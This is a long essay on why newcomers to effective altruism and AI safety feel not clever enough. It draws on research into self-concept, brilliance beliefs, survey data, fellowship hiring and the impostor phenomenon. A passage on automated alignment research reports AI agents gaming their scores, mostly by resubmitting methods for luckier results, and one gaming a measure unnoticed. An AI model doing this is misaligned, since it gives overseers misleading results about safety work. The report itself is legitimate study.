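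But Ben will probably compare himself with the people he notices, those who write posts and give talks, rather than with the average member. If they were the most capable quarter of his community, they would come from the top 4% of the population and all be more capable than him. That assumption exaggerates the problem, since some people post a lot simply because they are confident or have free time.

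Real communities also don't select people this neatly. Someone might join EA because an argument about malaria nets moved them. Nobody has measured where EA's members fall on any scale of ability, but many of them went to very selective universities, so a newcomer who was used to being the smartest person around can expect to rank considerably lower there.

Psychologists have studied schoolchildren in this position since 1984. Of two equally able students, the one at the more selective school tends to have a lower opinion of their academic ability, which psychologists call the "big-fish-little-pond effect." *The Big-Fish-Little-Pond Effect on Academic Self-Concept* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) combined 56 estimates from 33 studies of almost 1.3 million students. After accounting for each student's own achievement, it found that students whose class or school was one standard deviation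 above the mean in achievement rated themselves 0.28 standard deviations lower on average (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.32). A student of average confidence would drop from the 50th percentile to about the 39th. That drop is noticeable, but a confident person would still be fairly confident.

The estimates ranged from 0.06 to 0.76, and chance explained almost none of this variation. The effect was smallest in primary school (0.21) and largest in high school (0.32). The figure for college students, 0.23, combines only two estimates. At least one came from a study that followed people after they left school, so it probably shows how long a selective school's effect lasts rather than the effect of a selective university. *Big Fish in a Big Pond*, a 2011 study of first-year medical students, reported that no earlier work was known to have explicitly tested the effect at university level.

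The evidence is about children, and it may not carry over to adults in EA. Schoolchildren spend years with the same classmates and take the same tests, whereas two people at an EA conference may do completely different work and never meet again. There is also some doubt about why the effect happens. Hoferichter, Lätsch and colleagues (2018), in *The Big-Fish-Little-Pond Effect on the Four Facets of Academic Self-Concept*, note a criticism that researchers have attributed it to comparison with classmates without enough direct evidence. Another possible explanation is that teachers mark more harshly in strong classes. If harsher marks explain much of the effect, the nearest equivalent in AI safety is being turned down by a fellowship like MATS, and being around impressive people at a conference matters less.

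Even if the effect carries over, a person who lowers their opinion of themselves isn't necessarily mistaken. Ben is worse than most of his new peers. He goes wrong only if he concludes that he can't do useful work, because he can still do everything he could do before he met them.

### Believing that success takes brilliance

How much being behind bothers Ben probably depends on what he thinks success requires. If he thinks it takes training and effort, being behind is a reason to practise. But the same gap looks permanent if he thinks success in the field needs a raw talent that nobody can teach, a view called a brilliance belief.

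Leslie, Cimpian and colleagues published the best-known study of these beliefs in *Science* in 2015. They asked 1,820 academics in 30 disciplines at US universities how strongly they agreed that, for example, a top scholar in their discipline needs a special aptitude that can't be taught. They then compared each discipline's average answer with the proportion of its new PhDs who were women. Disciplines with stronger brilliance beliefs tended to have a smaller proportion of women, with a correlation of about −0.6. Philosophy and mathematics had some of the strongest brilliance beliefs.

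The study's theory is that people stereotype women as less likely to have this sort of talent. According to *STEM/Non-STEM Divide Structures Undergraduate Beliefs About Gender and Talent in Academia* (2019), which builds on the study, academics are thought to pass their beliefs about brilliance on to the public, where those beliefs combine with the stereotype and keep women out of certain fields.

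Ginther and Kahn, in *Comment on “Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines”* (2015), argued that mathematics, rather than beliefs about brilliance, explained the differences in women's representation. For 28 of the 30 disciplines, they added prospective students' average scores on the GRE, a US admissions test for graduate school. A discipline's average maths score had a correlation of −0.79 with its proportion of women, compared with −0.58 for brilliance beliefs. When they controlled for the maths score, the verbal score and the ratio of the two, the estimated effect of brilliance beliefs shrank from −0.51 to −0.16 and was no longer statistically significant. It was −0.03 when they gave more weight to disciplines with more respondents.

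In their *Response to Comment* (2015), Cimpian and Leslie objected that this model was unreliable because its variables overlapped so much. A ratio of two scores adds little information to the scores themselves, so it is hard to separate the effects of all three in one model. They calculated that the overlap was more than 100 times the recommended limit, and said that brilliance beliefs still had a separate effect in analyses without this problem.

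The critics' own results suggest that this objection is right but doesn't fully vindicate the original finding. In their weighted model, the standardised effects of the maths score and the ratio were about 14 and −17. Values beyond 1 are unusual, and ones this large are typical of variables that overlap too much. When Ginther and Kahn left the ratio out, the effect of brilliance beliefs was −0.32, a bit more than half its size before they added any test scores. With only 28 disciplines, an effect of that size could still be due to chance (p = 0.13). Mathematics probably explains part of the pattern, but there are too few academic disciplines to tell what explains the rest.

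Two later studies surveyed other groups about the same beliefs. Meyer, Cimpian and Leslie (2015), in *Women are underrepresented in fields where success is believed to require brilliance*, found that the fields members of the public think require brilliance also have fewer women. *Beliefs in “Brilliance” and Belonging Uncertainty in Male and Female STEM Students* (2019) surveyed university students and again found the strongest brilliance beliefs in physics and mathematics. But students in nearly every field were more likely to reject than accept statements that success requires brilliance, whereas the academics in the earlier 2015 study tended to agree with them. Some of this difference may be because the two surveys defined success differently. The students' beliefs also correlated with uncertainty about whether they belonged in their field, which is closer to feeling inadequate than the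 number of women with PhDs is.

Experiments are better at showing whether the message itself puts people off. Bian, Leslie and Cimpian (2017) ran four studies with 400 US children in total. Five-year-old boys and girls were about equally likely to think of their own gender as "really, really smart", but by six or seven, girls were less likely than boys to do so. In one study, 64 children aged six and seven heard about two unfamiliar games, one for children who are really smart and one for children who try really hard. Girls were less interested than boys in the first game and about as interested in the second. The sample was small, and children's interest in a game may not predict their later career choices.

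Bian and colleagues (2018) later tried something similar with adults, using descriptions of internships, degrees and jobs. Some participants read that the opportunity called for brilliance, and others that it called for dedication. Emphasising brilliance reduced women's interest compared with men's, partly because women expected to feel more anxious and to fit in less. Since only the description differed, this is good evidence that wording can change who is interested. But the opportunities were hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by saying they weren't interested.

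In the study closest to feeling not smart enough, Muradoglu and colleagues (2022) surveyed 4,870 US academics, from graduate students to professors, in more than 80 fields. Women, especially those from under-represented racial and ethnic groups, felt more like impostors in fields that people thought valued brilliance. So did academics early in their careers. However, everyone answered at a single point in time, so people who already felt like impostors may have been quicker to think that their colleagues valued brilliance. The survey also measured how people felt about their ability but not the ability itself, so we can't tell which of them were wrong.

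None of these researchers studied EA or AI safety. The main reason to think their findings apply is the two communities' origins. Two philosophers founded EA, and alignment research began largely as mathematical theory, so both may have inherited the attitudes of disciplines with very strong brilliance beliefs. Many people entering AI safety are also early in their careers. If a few people produce most of the results in AI safety, a brilliance belief might even be partly true there.

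The gender balance of AI safety also fits the theory, but is weak evidence for it. In a 2024 survey of alignment researchers by the technology company AE Studio, men outnumbered women by almost nine to one, compared with about two to one among people in EA. But alignment recruits heavily from software engineering and physics, and a commenter with access to MATS's applicant data put both fields at around 80% male. The ratio may also be changing. MATS reported 4.6 male applicants per female applicant for its winter 2023–24 programme, and 2.6 for the following summer's.

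### Misjudging what other members value

A newcomer might also feel inadequate because they overestimate how much everyone else cares about intelligence. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately reject a view they believe the others hold. This could happen in EA because people show how clever they are when they argue in public, but hardly anyone sees them answering emails on time or helping a colleague finish a report.

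The only direct evidence comes from AE Studio's 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers and a similar survey of about 250 people in EA. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) compares what respondents thought with what they expected their community to think. On most topics, people rated their agreement with a statement beginning "I think", and later with a matching one beginning "I think the community believes". According to the label on AE Studio's chart, the question on personal qualities was about the single quality that makes a person most effective or impactful.

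People in both groups overestimated how much their community valued high intelligence, by a factor of about 2.5 in the EA sample. They also underestimated how much others valued a strong work ethic, the ability to collaborate and people skills. On a related question about which skills are most worth developing, people in EA expected the community to favour research and coding more than it did, and to care less than it did about communicating ideas and being good with people.

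AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* gives the same factor of 2.5 for alignment researchers. The figure probably describes the EA sample instead, because the joint write-up reports a larger gap in that sample.

The wording of the question could produce a gap like this even if nobody misjudged anyone. Suppose 30% of members think intelligence is the most important quality, 25% choose work ethic, and the rest are split among other qualities. A perfectly informed member who has to name one quality for the community will name intelligence, the most popular answer. If everyone does this, 100% of the predictions will be for intelligence, more than three times the true figure. These numbers are invented, and this explanation fails if another quality was actually the most popular. But AE Studio suggests that a better survey would let people predict the whole spread of answers.

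Asking for a single quality also doesn't measure how much intelligence a person needs. Professional basketball players might well say that hard work matters most, because everyone they play with is already tall. AE Studio interprets its results similarly. It thinks members see intelligence as necessary but not sufficient, while believing that other members see it as basically sufficient. If so, the survey offers no reassurance to someone who worries that they fall below the necessary level, though it should be more reassuring to someone who is clever enough to do the work but less clever than their colleagues.

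The survey respondents may also be unrepresentative. AE Studio found nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and donated $40 to charity for each eligible person who completed a survey. One LessWrong user gave up partway, complaining that the survey was long, was poorly phrased in places and required answers to questions they didn't care about. They guessed that the people who finished it would be more junior and less involved than the phrase "alignment researcher" suggests. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment sample had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. About 18% of the sample, possibly including some of the same people, said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. These figures are reasonable evidence that the respondents weren't mostly beginners, but don't show that they were typical.

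The EA sample had a different bias. AE Studio's call for respondents counted people as actively involved if they spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause. A Forum reader objected that they gave all their income above a certain level to EA causes and volunteered for an animal charity, yet didn't qualify. AE Studio still welcomed answers from such people, but the wording may have put some of them off. We'd most like to know the impressions of people who are unsure whether they count as part of EA.

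The answers about AI risk suggest that the sample matters. The EA respondents predicted that the community would rate AI risk as more promising than they rated it themselves, and AE Studio took this as another case of members misjudging each other. A researcher who works on the much larger EA Survey disagreed, pointing out that highly involved people in that survey did give AI risk a high priority. AE Studio accepted that its respondents' predictions were closer to an earlier EA Survey than their own opinions were. The two surveys asked different questions, but the respondents may have understood the community well and been unusual members of it. The same could be true of their answers about intelligence.

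In a comment on the surveys, MATS said it was preparing a summary of interviews about what AI safety organisations look for in new people, and that these interviews broadly matched the surveys on the importance of soft skills and work ethic. So organisations probably care about more than cleverness. It is less certain that newcomers underestimate this, or that knowing it would make them feel better.

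### What newcomers meet first

People form an impression of EA and AI safety well before they know what most members think, and one of the first things they may notice is where members studied. For a time, the Centre for Effective Altruism directed much of its support for student groups to a short list of "focus universities", including Oxford, Harvard and Stanford. This made sense because an organiser can only run so many groups, and graduates of these universities are more likely than most to get influential jobs.

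When EA recruits at elite universities, a student elsewhere could easily read too much into it and conclude that EA had looked for useful people and decided there were none at their university. Getting into Oxford depends partly on schooling and family circumstances, and plenty of able students never apply or can't afford to move away. A person who grew up in council housing, started university at 24 and later co-founded an EA group said that only one of the five smartest and most impactful people they knew had been to an elite university. Recruiting at elite universities also strengthens the reference-group effect, since it raises the average academic record of the people newcomers meet.

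Unfamiliar vocabulary is another reason. On LessWrong, someone who "updated towards shorter timelines" now expects powerful AI to arrive sooner than they used to. The idea is simple, but a newcomer who doesn't know the phrase can't tell whether they are missing a definition or failing to understand a difficult argument. If this happens five times in one post, they may well decide they aren't clever enough to read it.

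Shulman and colleagues (2020) had 650 people read short passages about self-driving cars, robotic surgery and 3D bioprinting. Some read versions full of technical terms, and others read the same information in plain language. People who read the jargon found the passages harder, and they also felt less knowledgeable about science and less interested in it. Defining the terms made little difference, which suggests that someone writing a forum post would do better to replace jargon than to add a glossary. However, the study measured reactions immediately after reading, and someone who stays in the community for a few months will learn most of the words.

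Newcomers may also be wrong to treat jargon as a sign of superior ability. Brown, Anicich and Galinsky (2020) examined the titles of about 64,000 US dissertations and found more jargon in those from lower-ranked universities. In their experiments, people who felt they had lower status also used more jargon. The EA commenter who wrote "second moment" instead of "variance" fits this pattern. Some of the language that makes newcomers feel out of place may therefore come from people who feel the same way. But specialists also use a lot of jargon with each other because it saves time.

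People in EA and AI safety also talk more openly about intelligence than people in most workplaces do. AE Studio asked alignment researchers to describe the typical person in their field, and its summary of the answers, written by a language model, listed high intellectual capacity and mathematical ability among the main themes. Some respondents complained that the emphasis on intelligence could lead the field to overlook creativity. LessWrong's community surveys have even included a question about IQ. The average answer in 2014 was about 138, which would put the typical respondent in the top 1% of the population.

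An average IQ of 138 is intimidating, but only about a third of the people who took the survey gave a score. Many people have never taken a proper IQ test, and those who have are more likely to remember and report a high score than a disappointing one. A newcomer who scored 120 and looks at that average is comparing themselves with the people most willing to answer the question. Nobody has tested how reading such figures affects people's confidence, and some readers may enjoy being among such clever people.

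Some people who feel inadequate in these communities might have felt that way anywhere. When AE Studio gave its respondents a standard personality questionnaire, both groups scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, a tendency to feel anxiety and other negative emotions. This was the largest personality difference it found. The figures for the general population came from the paper that validated the questionnaire, so differences in age or education could explain part of the gap. But it wouldn't be surprising if communities that spend so much time thinking about disasters attracted people who worry a lot. If they do, they would contain many people who doubt themselves even if everyone wrote plainly and nobody mentioned IQ.

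## How much brilliance does AI safety research need?

Some AI safety research needs rare mathematical ability, but some comes from people who say they are bad at maths. People who disagree about how clever a researcher has to be often have different jobs in mind. They may also be disagreeing about how much more the best researchers achieve than everyone else, which has little to do with the minimum ability the work requires.

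### Do you have to be a genius?

In 2023 someone involved in AI safety complained on the EA Forum that some of the field's organisations, programme managers and coaches paid too much attention to whether a researcher was a "genius". The writer thought the word had no clear meaning, and that people who judge it may really be reacting to a researcher's nerves, unfamiliar way of talking or university. They also argued that most discoveries build gradually on many people's work. Their example was the structure of the atom, where Niels Bohr and others drew on ideas, some of them wrong, from little-known people. One was Antonius van den Broek, a lawyer and amateur physicist who proposed in 1911 that an element's number in the periodic table matches the charge of its nucleus.

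A commenter said the post would have been more convincing with examples of valuable AI safety research by people who are far from geniuses. Someone else thought this request was a bit unfair, because it would be awkward to describe a working researcher that way. The post's author replied that they often read very good research by people they didn't consider geniuses, but they wouldn't name anyone, since the judgement was subjective and didn't matter.

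The awkwardness is real, but this reply gives no evidence for the claim. If "genius" is too vague a term to identify geniuses, it is also too vague to show that the field can do without them. The example from atomic physics doesn't help much either, because historians remember the amateur who was right about the nucleus and forget those who contributed nothing useful.

In the same year, a LessWrong writer who claimed to be bad at maths and worse at machine learning could still list ten of their own posts that they thought were helpful. They had a bachelor's degree in computer science, had worked on game software, and had taken alignment seriously only since the year before. They argued that the bar was low because the field had at most about 300 people, who were confused about many things and mostly doing research that the writer didn't expect to be much use. They advised newcomers to start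 from the problem, work out what a solution would need, and learn things only as they needed them. They added that someone who hadn't read a pile of books first might even think of something others had missed.

This is at least a specific case, but the writer was judging their own posts, and someone who thought more highly of the field's other research might have judged the posts differently. One reader said the title had made them feel a little ashamed. They had left high school before learning the quadratic formula, could program only well enough to write FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise, and panicked when they tried to learn more. They thought they weren't qualified for technical research, and the writer accepted this as perfectly reasonable. So the writer also believes in a minimum, somewhere between this reader and a games programmer with a computer science degree.

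### Theory, experiments and engineering

Another EA Forum commenter pointed out that an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist won't necessarily be a top AI safety researcher, or vice versa. How much the two groups overlap depends on the kind of research.

Many theoretical researchers spend much of their time proving theorems or developing mathematical frameworks, according to 80,000 Hours. There are fewer jobs in theoretical work than in empirical work, especially for people who don't lead research. Someone who struggled with university mathematics is probably right to rule out theoretical work.

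For technical work in general, 80,000 Hours considers maths much less important than programming and practical machine learning. People need some calculus and linear algebra, and statistics can help, but most quantitative degrees cover all three. A research lead usually needs a PhD or several years of research experience, but many contributors have neither.

MATS weighted these priorities when it scored applicants to its empirical track for summer 2026. According to MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. Maths accounted for a fifth of technical execution, and machine-learning and software engineering for the rest, so maths made up 7% of the total score, less than half the weight of soft skills.

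People who are good at maths may also do better on research skills, so 7% probably understates how much being good at maths helps. Mentors made the final choice, and MATS (2026) found that their preferences differed. Mentors in interpretability, who try to work out what is happening inside a model, gave maths a lot of weight. Mentors working on how to control and oversee models put more weight on software engineering and soft skills.

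Engineering also has a high bar. In 2024 MATS interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders, for *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*. It concluded that many software developers would risk "drowning" in the huge codebases of companies like Anthropic or OpenAI. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team commented that one of the team's best-known papers would have been impossible without research engineers solving very hard problems. Someone who chooses engineering because they don't feel clever enough for research may find it harder than they expect.

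Employers seem fairly relaxed about credentials. Anthropic has taken more than 200 people into its research fellowship since early 2025, and it doesn't require a PhD, published papers or previous machine learning experience. It does want people who can carry out research, and over 65% of its fellows have published work from the fellowship. Not requiring a PhD helps capable people who don't have one, but it doesn't make the research any easier.

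### How much more the best researchers achieve

Someone who is good enough to do useful research may still wonder whether their work matters if a handful of people produce nearly all the important results. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. Whether it should discourage an ordinary researcher depends a lot on how heavy the tail is.

The table compares two hypothetical fields, each with 600 technical researchers, about as many as AI safety had in 2025. In both, six researchers are exceptional and the other 594 each produce one unit of useful work a year. An exceptional researcher produces three units a year in one field and 1,000 in the other.

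| | Worth 3 | Worth 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total output of the field | 612 units | 6,594 units |
| Share produced by the six exceptional researchers | 3% | 91% |
| Growth from adding 60 ordinary researchers | 9.8% | 0.9% |
| Net effect of one ordinary newcomer who takes up 5% of an exceptional researcher's time | +0.85 units | −49 units |

An ordinary researcher produces one unit of work in both fields. That unit is a much smaller share of the total in the second field, but this doesn't reduce what it achieves. The last row shows the real problem, which is that if exceptional researchers are worth 1,000 others, a newcomer who takes up their time without becoming exceptional does more harm than good. By the same arithmetic, an assistant who saves an exceptional researcher 5% of their time adds 50 units, far more than the assistant could produce alone.

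Few newcomers know which group they will end up in. Suppose one in 500 turns out to be exceptional. If exceptional people produce three units each, the average newcomer can expect to produce almost exactly one. If they produce 1,000 each, the average newcomer can expect to produce about three, two of which come from the small chance of being exceptional. So a very heavy tail makes it more worthwhile for people to find out how good they are, provided they can do so without taking much of anyone else's time.

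Nobody seems to have measured the tail in AI safety. In other sciences, the classic evidence comes from counting papers. Alfred Lotka found in 1926 that about 60% of authors in his records of chemistry and physics had published only one paper, and that the number who had published *n* papers was roughly 1/*n*² of that group. By this rule, about 6% would have published ten or more. This is very unequal, but most authors' paper counts are much closer together than 1 and 1,000.

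Paper counts are also a poor measure of value. One paper can matter more than fifty others combined, which would make the true tail heavier. On the other hand, some people with one paper may have left research for another job. MATS mentors have also rated their fellows' performance, with averages between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in four recent cohorts. But a ten-point scale can't record performance a thousand times better than the average, so these ratings can't show how heavy the tail is.

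A large gap in output doesn't require a large gap in intelligence. A researcher has to choose a question, design an experiment, write the code, notice mistakes, interpret the result, write it up, respond to criticism and get other people to use the work. If output is the product of how well someone does each of these eight tasks, a researcher who is 30% better than a colleague at every one will achieve about eight times as much (1.3⁸ ≈ 8.2). Several of the tasks depend on care, persistence or getting on with people. Colleagues can also divide them up, so someone weak at one may still be valuable in a team.

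The multiple is probably largest for people who decide what whole teams work on, because a bad choice can waste a year of everyone's work. It is probably much smaller for people running experiments that someone else designed. The heavy-tail argument therefore gives you more reason to doubt that you should lead a research programme than that you should work on one.

### What research teams say they lack

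MATS used its 2024 interviews to describe three types of researcher:

- **Connectors** come up with new approaches and link theory to experiments. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, is one of MATS's examples.
- **Iterators** run experiments quickly and use each result to decide what to try next. Ethan Perez, who works at Anthropic, is the main example.
- **Amplifiers** know enough to do research themselves but are best at communicating and at managing people and projects.

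Connectors come closest to the popular idea of a genius, but few organisations were looking for one. A small organisation usually starts with one connector's idea and needs other people to carry it out. Most employers wanted iterators, though those with 10 to 30 staff wanted amplifiers even more. According to one of the people behind the report, many interviewees asked for something like 50 more iterators, ten amplifiers to manage them, and one or two connectors.

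Another EA Forum commenter objected that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The interviews couldn't include organisations that nobody has founded yet, so they probably underestimate how much the field would gain from people with original ideas.

The Anthropic researcher who praised research engineers also said that managers were the most important people their team was trying to hire. In reply, the same person from MATS estimated that each manager makes room for five to ten more iterators and is responsible for about half of what the team produces, which makes a manager "worth" 2.5 to 5 employees. This is a rough guess at the value of being organised and good with people, and it is much smaller than 1,000. Ryan Kidd of MATS later told the podcast Into AI Safety that amplifiers were the "low-hanging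 fruit" for building the field.

The person from MATS also compared AI safety to a time in physics when "second-rate physicists could do first-rate work", a line they attributed to Paul Dirac. They meant that a young field has a lot of useful work that doesn't require brilliance. This is encouraging, though someone second-rate by Dirac's standards was still very good at physics. MATS thought that someone with proven technical ability could fairly quickly become an arguably useful iterator, with a problem to solve and a supportive community. People from outside the field might need six months or more of training first.

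By the end of 2025, employers still wanted iterators, but they had become very selective. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders that autumn and winter and found that there were too few senior researchers to supervise others. Organisations therefore preferred people who could work without much help from the start. A recommendation from a trusted researcher who had worked with the candidate counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications.

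MATS called research taste perhaps the most essential skill, and the hardest to teach. A person with good research taste picks promising questions, keeps projects to a sensible size and decides what to do next without constant guidance. People can develop it through experience, but that usually means working with a good supervisor, and there aren't enough of them. A newcomer might therefore be intelligent enough for the job but unable to get the experience.

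The interviews covered fewer people in governance. Employers there most often found that candidates lacked knowledge of how government works and patience with people who disagree. Candidates with strong technical or analytical skills often lacked both. This doesn't show whether governance jobs are easier to get.

### What fellowship acceptance rates show

Research fellowships can provide supervised experience, but most reject nearly all applicants. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, typically accepts around 3% of applicants and says similar programmes accept 1–5%. SPAR, where people apply to join particular mentors' projects, reports higher acceptance rates in *Advice for applying*. In *Summer 2025*, MATS gives the number of fellows in that summer's programme, and yeedrag (2025) repeats an acceptance rate they had heard for the following round in *2026 Winter AI Safety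 Fellowship Application Experiences Results*.

| Programme | Acceptance rate | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATS, summer 2025 | about 7% | 98 fellows from 1,454 completed applications |
| MATS, winter 2025–26 | about 8% | what yeedrag had heard |
| MATS, summer 2026 | about 5% | about 120 offers to 2,203 applicants |
| Pivotal, 2026 | about 3% | its usual rate |
| SPAR, autumn 2025 | 13% | people who applied to one or two projects |
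| SPAR, autumn 2025 | 20% | people who applied to three to five projects |
| SPAR, autumn 2025 | 33% | people who applied to six to ten projects |

The 8% figure is hearsay but plausible. MATS's records for that round show 117 offers to applicants who had taken its coding test, out of 1,296 completed applications, or 9%.

An acceptance rate depends on the number of applicants and places, neither of which measures how difficult the research is. Suppose all 600 or so people MATS passed on to mentors in 2026 could have done the work. With 120 places, MATS would still have turned away about 480 of them. With 300 places, it would have accepted 14% of all applicants instead of 5%, without the research being any easier.

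Even the length of the application form can change the acceptance rate. yeedrag spent 22 hours applying to MATS, including four on the general application and 13 on questions for particular mentors. For summer 2026, MATS shortened the general application so that most people could finish it in one or two hours. If more people applied as a result, the acceptance rate would fall even though the standard hadn't changed. Competition also varies within a programme. SPAR's projects in autumn 2025 received between five and 249 applications each.

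But bad luck and crowding probably don't explain every rejection. If each SPAR application were a separate draw with the same odds, the 13% success rate for people who applied to one or two projects would imply about 50% for someone who applied to eight. The actual rate for people who applied to six to ten was 33%. People may have added projects that suited them less, or mentors may have tended to turn down the same applicants.

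MATS has also looked at whether what gets applicants admitted predicts how well they do as fellows. In three cohorts, a randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher coding-test score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time. Among those admitted, however, coding scores barely correlated with mentors' later ratings (−0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, with about 60 to 70 fellows in each cohort).

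Coding ability may still matter, because mentors rated only people who had been admitted, and someone admitted with a low coding score probably had another strength that made up for it. But the results do suggest that among people good enough to be admitted, a slightly higher test score is little help in predicting how well someone will do.

The rest of the application wasn't much more informative. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that everything MATS could measure together accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts. Some of that is probably chance, because a formula with several variables will always partly fit the ratings of 60 people. MATS concluded that applications can at best identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and that ranking the strongest applicants is largely guesswork.

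Rejected applicants therefore vary widely. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* separates "near misses", who would have been a good fit if there had been room, from "long-shots", who are probably unskilled or "not highly intelligent" and might not be a good fit even with more training. Many organisations send both groups the same letter.

### How AI is changing the skills that teams want

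AI agents can now do much of the work teams wanted iterators for, at least on problems where results can be scored. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them. They gave AI agents the task of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, the agents recovered 97% of the performance that weak supervision normally loses, after 800 combined hours of work at about $22 an hour.

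In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe a broader experiment on ten kinds of bad behaviour in small AI models, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour, checked the score and tried again. For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then tested.

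In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, people submitted ideas for seven of the ten alignment problems, and the AI agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers earned $150 an hour. Starting agents with a human idea didn't improve their results.

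The humans couldn't see how their idea had done and try again, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. So the experiment doesn't show that an agent's typical idea is better than a researcher's. That may not be much comfort to someone hoping to be hired to run experiments, because an employer with a measurable problem can buy 150 cheap attempts and use the best one.

Someone still has to decide what to measure. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents look for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. They don't claim that their results extend to open-ended research where nobody has a reliable score.

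Someone also has to notice when a good score is misleading. The team caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same method to get a luckier result. In Arcadia Impact's *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a researcher who knew the task well didn't notice that an agent had spent some of its time gaming the measure. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

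AI is much worse at research taste. In *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), experienced safety researchers scored research proposals written by an AI, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then scored the proposals again. Models were tested on 92 pairs of these proposals and had to pick the one in each pair that the researchers' scores favored. *TASTE* estimates that another researcher would get 77% right. The best model, Claude Fable 5, got 60%, and guessing would get 50%. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so even the 60% might have been mostly luck.

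Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, since Fable 5 got 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different research questions. But being good at other work didn't seem to help much. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance despite being among the best models at general multi-step tasks. *TastyBench*, an earlier test, also found that models were bad at predicting which papers would quickly gain citations, though it cautions that citations may be a flawed measure of taste.

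Human taste didn't look very dependable either. The researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed only 53% of the time before their discussions. This rose to 68% after discussion, counting only the judgements they felt strongly about, and to 77% once the team kept only pairs with clearly different scores. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* calculated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which may not be enough to form a considered opinion. Even so, experienced researchers apparently can't agree on a good proposal after a quick read, though employers say they want research taste above almost anything else.

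In the late-2025 interviews, MATS heard that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than junior ones. Senior engineers notice when the AI has designed something badly, while junior engineers often accept poor code that somebody then has to rewrite. Employers expected to need fewer junior people to carry out technical work within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the day-to-day experiments.

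That makes the 2023 advice that the bar is low less reliable for anyone who planned to contribute by carrying out other people's ideas competently. People who aren't geniuses can still do useful work, such as designing fair tests and spotting suspicious results. Both take knowledge and care, and people get better at them with practice. Someone who programs slowly but keeps checking whether the numbers make sense may have a better chance than they did three years ago.

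## How can someone tell a fair judgement from misplaced self-doubt?

A person can know what abilities AI safety research requires and still not know whether they have them. If they feel inadequate, friends may tell them they have impostor syndrome, the popular name for the impostor phenomenon. The friends may be right, but by definition only capable people have it. To know that they have it, the person would first have to know that they are capable, which is what they were unsure about.

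### A belief that survives success

The psychologists Pauline Clance and Suzanne Imes came up with the term "imposter phenomenon" after five years of working with more than 150 successful women in therapy, discussion groups and college classes. *The Imposter Phenomenon in High Achieving Women* (Clance and Imes, 1978) describes women who believed they weren't intelligent and had fooled everyone who thought otherwise, though many had doctorates or respected jobs. One expected her doctoral exam to expose her as a phony. Her chairman then told her that her paper was one of the best he had seen in his career.

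Clance and Imes were surprised that repeated success didn't end the women's belief that they were frauds. They noticed that some of the women worked extremely hard to avoid exposure, which brought good results but didn't ease their doubts about their intelligence. Others told their professors what they wanted to hear, so they never found out what anyone would have thought of their own ideas. Some won over a mentor they admired, then decided the mentor had responded to their charm. These women also thought a really bright person wouldn't need anyone's approval, so looking for it seemed to prove they were frauds.

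These clinical observations had no comparison group, and the impression that men have the problem much less often looks exaggerated. *Rethinking the impostor phenomenon* (Gisselbaek, Seyour and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 115 studies in which women scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than men on average. With a gap that small, a randomly chosen woman would score higher than a randomly chosen man about 58% of the time.

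### Why nobody knows how common it is

Most researchers use a questionnaire that Clance developed. People rate 20 statements from 1 to 5, including one about fearing that others will discover how much knowledge or ability they lack, and the ratings add up to a score between 20 and 100. Some researchers call scores of 41–60 moderate, 61–80 frequent and anything higher intense. Others count everyone above a single cutoff, often 62.

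The impostor questionnaire doesn't test competence. In *Measuring the Impostor Phenomenon*, Holmes, Kertay and colleagues (1993) gave it to 62 people whom a clinician or interviewer had separately classified as impostors or not. All 26 "impostors" scored at least 62, and the highest score among the other 36 was 67. But the researchers had told the clinicians to look for people who had already shown they were competent, and had accepted students only if they reported good grades. Someone who is bad at their job and afraid that their manager will notice could easily score 75.

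The share of people counted as having impostor syndrome also depends heavily on the cutoff score. Bravata, Watts and colleagues (2019), in *Prevalence, Predictors, and Treatment of Impostor Syndrome*, reviewed 62 studies and found estimates from 9% to 82%. In a study of 654 Korean Catholics, 24% had the impostor phenomenon with a cutoff of 62, and 39% with a cutoff of 58. In *Imposter Syndrome Among Pre-service Educators and the Importance of Emotion Regulation*, about 93% of 1,643 trainee teachers scored above 40, 55% above 60 and 13% above 80.

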